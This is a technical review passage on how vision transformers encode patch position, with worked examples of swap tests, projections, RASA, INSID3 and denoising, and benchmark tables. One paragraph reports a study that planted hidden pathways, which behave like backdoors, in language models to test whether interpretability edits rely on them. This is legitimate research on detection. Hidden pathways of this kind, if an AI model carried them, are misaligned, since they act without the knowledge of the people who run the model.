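An edited patch vector may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. The paper calls such departures harmless when later layers ignore them and "pernicious" when they trigger computations that the model does not normally perform.

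The other-place swap is a combination of this kind. The swapped latents indicate one place, while the error term and the remaining latents still hold traces of the original place. A probe trained on the swapped vectors could still identify the original place for 50–90% of patches. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this contradiction, which no real photograph would produce.

Checking that the edited vectors look normal would not be enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which edits relied on them. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", successful edits that used a planted pathway tended to produce vectors closer to natural ones than other successful edits did. The problem may be rare in some models. In unmodified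 GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on unusual activity in later layers, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% for one editing method on one task.

Those figures concern edits that produce a specific predicted answer. For the swap in vision models, the only prediction is that accuracy will fall, and almost any damage can cause that. Liu and Chen test a successful edit by holding later units within their normal range and measuring how much of the effect remains. The same test would suit the swap. If most of the drop in accuracy remained, unusual activity in those units would be a less likely cause.

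The evidence is also narrow, because the SAEs are at one early block and all the models are small or base size and take 224-pixel images. DINO, the only one of the four SAE-edited models trained without labels, has no classifier, so the edits give no accuracy figure for it. The edits also cannot show whether DINOv2 relies on the "left", "right" and "bottom" latents that Fel and colleagues found in it.

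### Needing position and having learned to rely on it

Removing position from a trained model shows what that model relies on, but researchers have to train a model without a positional signal to learn what the task requires. Performance drops much less in that case than when position is removed after training.

*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) trained a ViT-B without labels and found that position added only 1.6 points. The small models that Mannes trained on 100 ImageNet classes gained more from it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, trained DINOv3's architecture from scratch, also on 100 ImageNet classes.

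| Comparison | With position (%) | Without (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding removed after training, supervised ViT-B | 81.2 | 24.9 | 56.3 |
| Embedding removed after training, DeiT-III | 84.6 | 23.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotations removed after training, RoPE ViT-B | 84.6 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| Never supplied, *An Empirical Study* | 76.5 | 74.9 | 1.6 |
| Never supplied, Mannes, compared with APE | 64.1 | 56.8 | 7.2 |
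| Never supplied, Mannes, compared with RoPE | 69.0 | 56.8 | 12.2 |
| Never supplied, Liu and colleagues, compared with APE | 66.0 | 63.6 | 2.4 |
| Never supplied, Liu and colleagues, compared with RoPE | 68.1 | 63.6 | 4.5 |

The large losses in the first three rows don't mean that recognising objects depends mostly on position. Those models always received the positional signal during training, so they never learned to work without it and fail when it is removed. A model trained without position learns to use the contents of the patches instead.

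Positional information helps more when the image content is degraded. Mannes compressed the test images so heavily that they lost most of their texture. Models without position lost 65% of their accuracy, compared with 43% for models with APE and 30% for models with RoPE. Models that had an embedding but saw reshuffled patches throughout training lost 63%, so the embedding helps only if it matched the patches' real locations during training.

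Training without positional encoding also lowers performance on tasks that label individual patches. In *Patch-level Representation Learning for Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2022), DINO scored 55.1 on a video segmentation test when trained with positional encoding and 51.7 without it.

Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, tested already trained models on stereo matching, which means finding the same spot in two photographs taken from slightly different viewpoints. Zeroing DINOv2's position embeddings raised the average error from 12.6 to 38.1. Shuffling them differently in the two views raised it to 65.3, but shuffling them the same way in both views lowered it to 9.9, below the intact model's error.

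The last result provides little evidence about whether the model's own layers use position, because it is the matching procedure that exploits position in the output vectors. Matching spots lie at nearly the same place in both photographs of a stereo pair. A positional code shared by the two views therefore pulls each match towards the same place in the other photograph, which is close to the right answer whatever the patches show.

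### Training without an injected signal

Liu and colleagues also trained a model that did better than those with positional encodings, although it receives no position as input. During training, two small networks try to predict each patch's row and column from its final vector. The training loss is

L = L_task + λ L_spatial,

where L_spatial is the error of these predictions and λ sets how much it counts. After training, the researchers discard the two small networks and keep the vision transformer.

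| Training method (ViT-B) | ImageNet-100 accuracy (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K mIoU (%) | Relative depth error, Hypersim (%), lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position | 63.64 | 17.36 | 28.15 |
| APE | 66.01 | 17.91 | 28.07 |
| RoPE | 68.09 | 17.99 | 27.28 |
| No injected position, coordinate loss | 72.26 | 19.85 | 25.35 |

This does not prove that vision transformers can do without position, because the coordinate loss rewards the model for having position in its patch vectors. No layer receives a positional signal, so the model has to infer each patch's place from the patches' content, much as a person solving a jigsaw puts blue pieces at the top and looks for edges that continue each other. As in any model without a positional signal, shuffling the patches would leave each patch's vector unchanged, including its inferred coordinates.

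Such a model could be harder to interpret than an ordinary one. Its vectors should have a strong positional component on normal photographs, and an SAE might well learn a "top row" latent. But if the patches were shuffled, that latent would follow them to their new positions, just as a sky latent does.

The gain may come from the extra training signal rather than from dropping the encoding, because Liu and colleagues did not add the coordinate loss to a model with APE or RoPE. The learned coordinates also seem partly tied to grid size. On images of 160 pixels instead of 224, accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with 8 for RoPE, though training on several sizes reduced the drop to about 4. Liu and colleagues trained all these models from scratch at moderate resolution and leave large-scale pretraining to future work.

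### What a particular latent represents

The claim that the whole network needs position neither implies nor follows from the claim that a particular latent represents only position. The model could depend heavily on position while a given positional latent has no effect on its output, because other latents and the SAE's error also contain positional information. A latent could also affect the output while responding to a mixture of position and content, like the one for blue patches near the top of a photograph.

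The two swaps can help to distinguish these cases if researchers apply them to a single latent:

| What the latent represents | Swap with the same place in another image | Swap with another place in the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Position only, used by the model | Little effect | Harm |
| Content only, used by the model | Harm | Harm if it matters where the content is |
| Position and content, used by the model | Harm | Harm |
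| Anything the model does not use | Little effect | Little effect |

The other-place swap alone can't show whether the model uses position, because scrambling a sky latent across an image could also lower accuracy. The same-place swap separates sky from position. In the matched-baselines example, latent A fires on every top patch and latent B fires on 73% of them, mostly those that show sky. Swapping activations at the same place between random pairs of images would leave latent A unchanged on every top patch but change latent B on 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39% of them.

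Mannes and colleagues swapped their latents as a group, so their result supports the first row of the table only for the set of about 20 as a whole. A single latent in the set might do nothing, or might carry a little content that matters for a few classes but disappears in an average over 1,000. They also picked the most selective latents in the dictionary. Latents that cover half the grid or respond to blue near the top would need their own tests.

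## Can the positional part be removed from patch features?

Judging by the methods researchers have tried, position can be only partly removed from patch features. Most of these methods leave some positional information in the vectors, and several also delete content. Edits in the middle of a network harm classification because later layers depend on position. But many researchers work with the vectors from the last block, which they match between images, cluster or train probes on. They can alter these vectors freely because no later layer uses them.

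### Subtracting the average at each place

The simplest method subtracts the positional component:

x′(n,p) = x(n,p) − a(p).

After the subtraction, every position has the same average vector. No component of the vector correlates with row or column across the dataset, so a linear regression trained on all the patches can do no better than predicting the center of the grid for every patch.

But a(p) also contains the average content at place p. Suppose one number in the patch vector is higher by 3 on every top patch and by 1 on every sky patch. As in the earlier examples, 80% of top patches and 10% of bottom patches show sky.

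| Patch | Raw value | Minus the average over photographs | Minus the average over shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, sky | 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Top, no sky | 3 | −0.8 | −0.45 |
| Bottom, sky | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Bottom, no sky | 0 | −0.1 | −0.45 |

The average over photographs is 3.8 at the top and 0.1 at the bottom. Subtracting it removes the positional offset of 3, but also removes 0.8 of the sky signal at the top and only 0.1 at the bottom. The same sky now has a value of 0.2 at the top and 0.9 at the bottom, so the correction has created a new dependence on position.

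Averages over shuffled patches, as in the RPI test, avoid this. The result is perfect here only because the example assumes that a patch's sky signal doesn't depend on its neighbours. Noise images also look the same at every position, but an average taken from them may be too large or too small for photographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that positional patterns appear stronger, or less mixed with content, on images unlike the training data.

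### Projecting out positional directions

A projection removes whole directions instead of a fixed offset. Fel and colleagues took the weight vectors of their position classifier for DINOv2 as the positional directions. If the columns of a matrix B are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span these directions, the projection is

x′ = x − BBᵀx.

Here is the calculation for vectors with three coordinates and two positional directions, w₁ = (3, 4, 0) for the row and w₂ = (3, 4, 5) for the column:

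1. Scale w₁ to length 1. This gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).
2. Subtract from w₂ its part along u. Since w₂·u = 5, this leaves (3, 4, 5) − 5u = (0, 0, 5), which scales to v = (0, 0, 1). This step is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation.
3. Take a patch vector x = (2, 1, 3) and measure it along both directions: x·u = 2 and x·v = 3.
4. Subtract both parts: x′ = (2, 1, 3) − 2u − 3v = (0.8, −0.6, 0).

Both w₁·x′ and w₂·x′ are now zero for every patch, so a predictor with these weights gives the same answer for every patch.

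The projection deletes whatever lies along u and v, including content. If sky adds (1, 0, 0) to a patch vector, only (0.64, −0.48, 0) remains, which has length 0.8. If sky adds a vector along u, the projection deletes all of it.

The damage depends on how many directions the researcher removes. In DINOv2's early layers, removing all 256 position vectors could delete up to a third of the 768 dimensions. In the last layers, where those vectors lie close to a plane, removing far fewer directions can eliminate most of the positional part.

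### Repeating the projection

Venkataramanan and colleagues included a repeated projection in their Franca model and called it RASA, for "removal of absolute spatial attributes". In each round, they train a predictor with two outputs, σ(w₁·x) and σ(w₂·x), to match a patch's row and column on a scale from 0 to 1. The sigmoid function σ keeps each output within that range. They convert w₁ and w₂ to perpendicular unit vectors u and v, as above, and subtract the projection:

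x′ = x − (u·x)u − (v·x)v = (I − uuᵀ − vvᵀ)x,

where I is the identity matrix. Their paper prints the matrix as I − uuᵀ + vvᵀ, which contradicts its own subtraction step and probably lacks a pair of brackets. In the example above, the printed version would turn (2, 1, 3) into (0.8, −0.6, 6), doubling the part along v instead of removing it.

After one round, the old predictor outputs σ(0) = 0.5 for both coordinates of every patch, which is the centre of the grid. Other directions may still predict the coordinates, so the researchers train a new predictor on the projected vectors and repeat. The prediction error typically levels off within nine rounds. They use eight, which remove at most 16 of the base-size model's 768 dimensions. The projection matrices from all the rounds multiply into a single matrix that merges with the weights of the last layer, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

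An ablation on the base-size model isolates RASA from Franca's other changes. It uses in-context segmentation, which labels each patch by finding similar patches in labelled images. The table also includes results for different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds of RASA | VOC mIoU (%) | ADE20K mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 76.2 | 34.2 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 34.6 |
| 6 | 76.4 | 34.8 |
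| 8 | 76.7 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 35.1 |

Eight rounds gained 0.5 points on VOC and 0.3 on ADE20K. On ADE20K, the versions with one to six rounds scored below the untreated model, so the 0.3 gain at the best setting is weak evidence of a benefit. The paper's main comparison shows a rise from 31.6 to 35.0 on ADE20K, but it combines RASA with fine-tuning on larger images, and the fine-tuning must account for most of the rise.

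Scores for segmentation with a trained linear layer stayed at 89.4 on VOC and 46.0 on ADE20K. Such a layer can learn to ignore a few positional directions, whereas a search for similar patches uses the whole vector.

RASA can also miss some positional information, because its predictor relies on numbers that rise or fall steadily along the rows or columns. A number that is high at the centre and falls towards every edge doesn't by itself help predict either coordinate, so RASA can leave it in place. Pawlowsky and colleagues found such radial patterns in DINOv2's output. A classifier with a separate class for each position could detect them.

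### Removing position from DINOv3

*INSID3* obtains the positional directions from a single image of random noise. It passes the noise through DINOv3, stacks the patch vectors as the rows of a matrix F, and computes the singular value decomposition F = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the patch vectors extend along them. The method projects out the first s directions.

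The paper sets s to 500, and the large DINOv3 it uses has 1,024 dimensions, so the projection removes nearly half of them. A smooth code for row and column should take up far fewer. Some of the 500 directions probably reflect random differences between noise patches or, because the formula doesn't subtract the mean, the average response to noise.

Matching still improves. In the SPair-71k test, a model receives a marked point on an object in one photograph and must find the corresponding point on a similar object in another. The table gives the percentage of answers within a fixed distance of the right point.

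| Model | Original features | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| DINOv3 base | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| DINOv3 large | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| DINOv2 | 50.5 | 50.8 |

Removing the positional part improves matching very little for DINOv2, even though a regression can predict a patch's coordinates from the model's output quite accurately. A positional signal can be easy for a probe to decode and still be too weak to affect which vectors are most similar. A small gain in matching is therefore a poor guide to how much positional information a probe could use.

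Removing too many directions reversed the gains in a segmentation test. *INSID3* uses the projected vectors to compare two images but keeps the original ones to group patches within an image, where spatial structure helps.

Later work uses the same projection. *DINO-KNN* (2026) computes the directions once and reuses them for all images and datasets before labelling patches by their nearest neighbours. *Lens* (2026), a search system for satellite images, estimates the directions from an image of constant colour. A search index has to match similar objects wherever they appear in a tile, and positional information would produce false matches between different objects in the same position.

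Choosing a different layer can also help. *AutoRASOR* (2026), a system that operates an electron microscope, compared DINOv3's patch vectors across 45 microscope images. Patches near the edge resembled an edge patch more strongly in later layers than in earlier ones, and the same was true of patches near the centre and a central patch. An earlier layer may therefore need less correction for images of uniform texture, if it represents the texture well enough.

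### Averaging shifted and flipped copies

Chen and colleagues average the vectors for the same content at several positions, rather than estimating positional directions. They shift an image by whole patches, flip some copies left to right, and run each copy through the model. They then move every output vector back to where its content lay in the original image and average the vectors at each location. This takes under 200 milliseconds and requires no training.

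How much positional information averaging removes depends on the transformations. Suppose one number in the vector equals the patch's column, from 1 to 14. A horizontal flip moves content from column 3 to column 12, and the average of 3 and 12 is 7.5. The average is 7.5 for all the other columns too, so the left-to-right gradient disappears.

Now suppose one number in a patch's feature vector equals the patch's row. Left-to-right flips don't change it, so only the shifts can help. If the shifts move content from row 7 to each of rows 5 to 9 equally often, the number averages 7 for that content. It averages 8 for content from row 8, so the top-to-bottom gradient remains. Small shifts smooth out fine positional patterns, but removing a steady gradient requires shifts that carry the content across the whole grid.

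*INSID3* compared its projection with averaging over views that included upside-down flips and changes of perspective. On COCO photographs, segmentation scored 54.5% with no correction, 55.7% with four views averaged, 56.5% with twelve, and 57.6% with the projection. Averaging needs a pass through the model for every view, while the projection needs only one matrix multiplication.

Chen and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by using the averages only to train a copy of the model that has registers. For CLIP, this raised the average segmentation score across eight tests from 32.2% to 41.9%. But most of CLIP's artefacts do not seem tied to fixed places, so much of this gain probably has little to do with position.

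### The neural-field denoiser

In 2024, Yang and colleagues had already used many views of one image, but they gave position a separate term, the g in their split of the output into f + g + h. The content term f is a neural field, a small network that takes a location in the photograph and returns a feature vector. The position term g has one vector for each place in the grid. For a crop whose output at some place is y, the researchers adjust both terms to minimise

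1 − cos(y, f + g) + ‖y − (f + g)‖.

A dog's nose appears at different places in different crops, but f must assign it the same vector each time. g captures whatever stays at the same place while the content moves. Halfway through, the researchers freeze g and use h to fit part of what remains.

Fitting these terms separately for every image is slow. They therefore used 10,000 cleaned images to train a single transformer block, the denoiser, which predicts f directly from a model's ordinary output. These are the results for the base-size DINOv2:

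| Test | Original | Denoised |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, VOC2012 (mIoU, %) | 83.60 | 84.84 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | 47.29 | 48.66 |
| Depth, NYUv2 (% of pixels within a factor of 1.25) | 86.88 | 87.58 |
| Object discovery, VOC2007 (% of images) | 30.8 | 58.0 |

DeiT-III improved at segmentation but lost slightly on the same depth measure, from 72.16% to 71.36%.

The large gain in object discovery may not come from position. The test finds objects without labels and uses the length of each patch vector as a sign of an object, so unusually long vectors in the background can cause errors. In an earlier study that Yang and colleagues quote, register tokens, which address those long vectors, raised a large DINOv2's score from 35.3% to 55.4%. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their own runs, where the base-size model with registers scored 38.0%.

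Another test separates the effect of averaging from that of the position term. With pixels labelled by their nearest neighbours, DINOv2's original features scored 65.35% on VOC2012. Fitting f alone, which amounts to averaging many crops, raised this to 67.81%. Adding the position term, g, raised it to 70.82%, and adding h raised it to 70.94%. The position term therefore accounts for about half of the total gain.

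### How much position is left

Pawlowsky and colleagues measured how much positional information remained by regressing patch coordinates on the features of a small DINOv2 model. The table gives R² for several treatments.

| Treatment | Microscope images | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Four most positional numbers set to zero | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Neural-field denoiser | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
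| Retraining with distance-based encoding | −0.06 | 0.26 | −0.91 |

The denoiser barely reduced R². It weakened the left-to-right gradient but strengthened the top-to-bottom one. This may be because it learned from ordinary photographs, whose content varies with height, but nobody has shown this.

Only retraining removed nearly all the positional information that a regression could recover. The new model was trained to imitate the original DINOv2, whose vectors contain position, but its distance-based encoding gave it no way to reproduce that position. The positional patterns came back in a control run that used an absolute sinusoidal encoding. Some of the texture photographs contain real gradients of colour or depth, which may explain the R² of 0.26.

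Retraining also has drawbacks. On images much larger than those in training, the new model's features reflected local colour and texture more than whole objects. Computing all the distances also tripled the memory needed for a large image.

The retrained model scored 76.9% on VOC2012 segmentation, against 76.2% for the original, and 23.9% on ADE20K, against 24.0%. The scores hardly changed even though retraining had removed almost all the readable position. The denoiser improved benchmark scores but left most of the readable position in place. A better score after a correction is therefore not evidence that a latent or probe is free of position.

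Position mattered more when labels were scarce. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a classifier on a few hand-drawn labels in microscope images of battery electrodes. The classifier missed some materials at the centre or bottom of the image when it used features from DINOv2 or the denoiser. Its predictions were much more even across the image when it used the retrained model's features.

### What linear methods miss

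Position can also change how strongly a vector responds to content. Suppose one number in the vector is +2 or −2 at the centre of the grid and +1 or −1 at the edge, with the sign set by the content and both signs equally common. The average is zero at both places, so mean subtraction changes nothing, and a linear probe trained on this number wouldn't learn to tell the centre from the edge. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent that activates only when the number is above 1.5 would fire only at the centre. Projecting the number out would remove this positional effect, but it would also remove the content the number encodes.

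The denoiser's split has a separate term, h, for such joint effects, but this doesn't guarantee that the content term is free of positional information. DINOv2's content term still had an information coefficient of 0.22 with position, though the composition of photographs may account for some of that.

Correcting the vectors does not change how photographs are composed. Like the sky, distant, hazy objects tend to lie near the top of the image, so a latent that responds to haze could still look like a sky latent even if the correction removed the positional signal perfectly.

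### When to remove position and when to keep it

Removing position makes sense for comparing patches across images, as in matching, retrieval and clustering, because unrelated patches can have similar features when they share a position. It also makes sense for probes trained on few labels and for images with no preferred direction, such as microscope sections. The positional directions or averages to be removed should come from noise, uniform images or shuffled patches, so that the correction doesn't also remove information about the typical layout of photographs.

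The positional part can stay in the features if a probe is only meant to find sky in ordinary photographs. For testing whether the vectors represent sky itself, the coordinates-only predictor and the position-matched score are more direct than removing the positional part.

An SAE meant to explain the model should normally learn from the original vectors, because later layers use the positional signal in them. If positional latents take up too much of the dictionary, the researcher can subtract a fixed vector for each place before encoding and add it back after decoding:

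x̂ = SAE(x − a(p)) + a(p).

This replaces the SAE's single bias with one for each position, and the reconstructed vector keeps the positional information the model relies on. The explanation must then include a(p) as well as the latents. The choice of images for the average also matters, because subtracting an average over photographs would make a sky latent's input weaker at the top than at the bottom, as in the first table.

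Researchers can check any correction by training new coordinate probes, including a nonlinear one, on the corrected features, and by removing the same number of random directions for comparison. They can also compare the position-matched score before and after the correction. Subtracting a(p) doesn't change this score for a linear probe with fixed weights, but a projection can. If the score falls after a projection, the projection has removed content that the probe was using.
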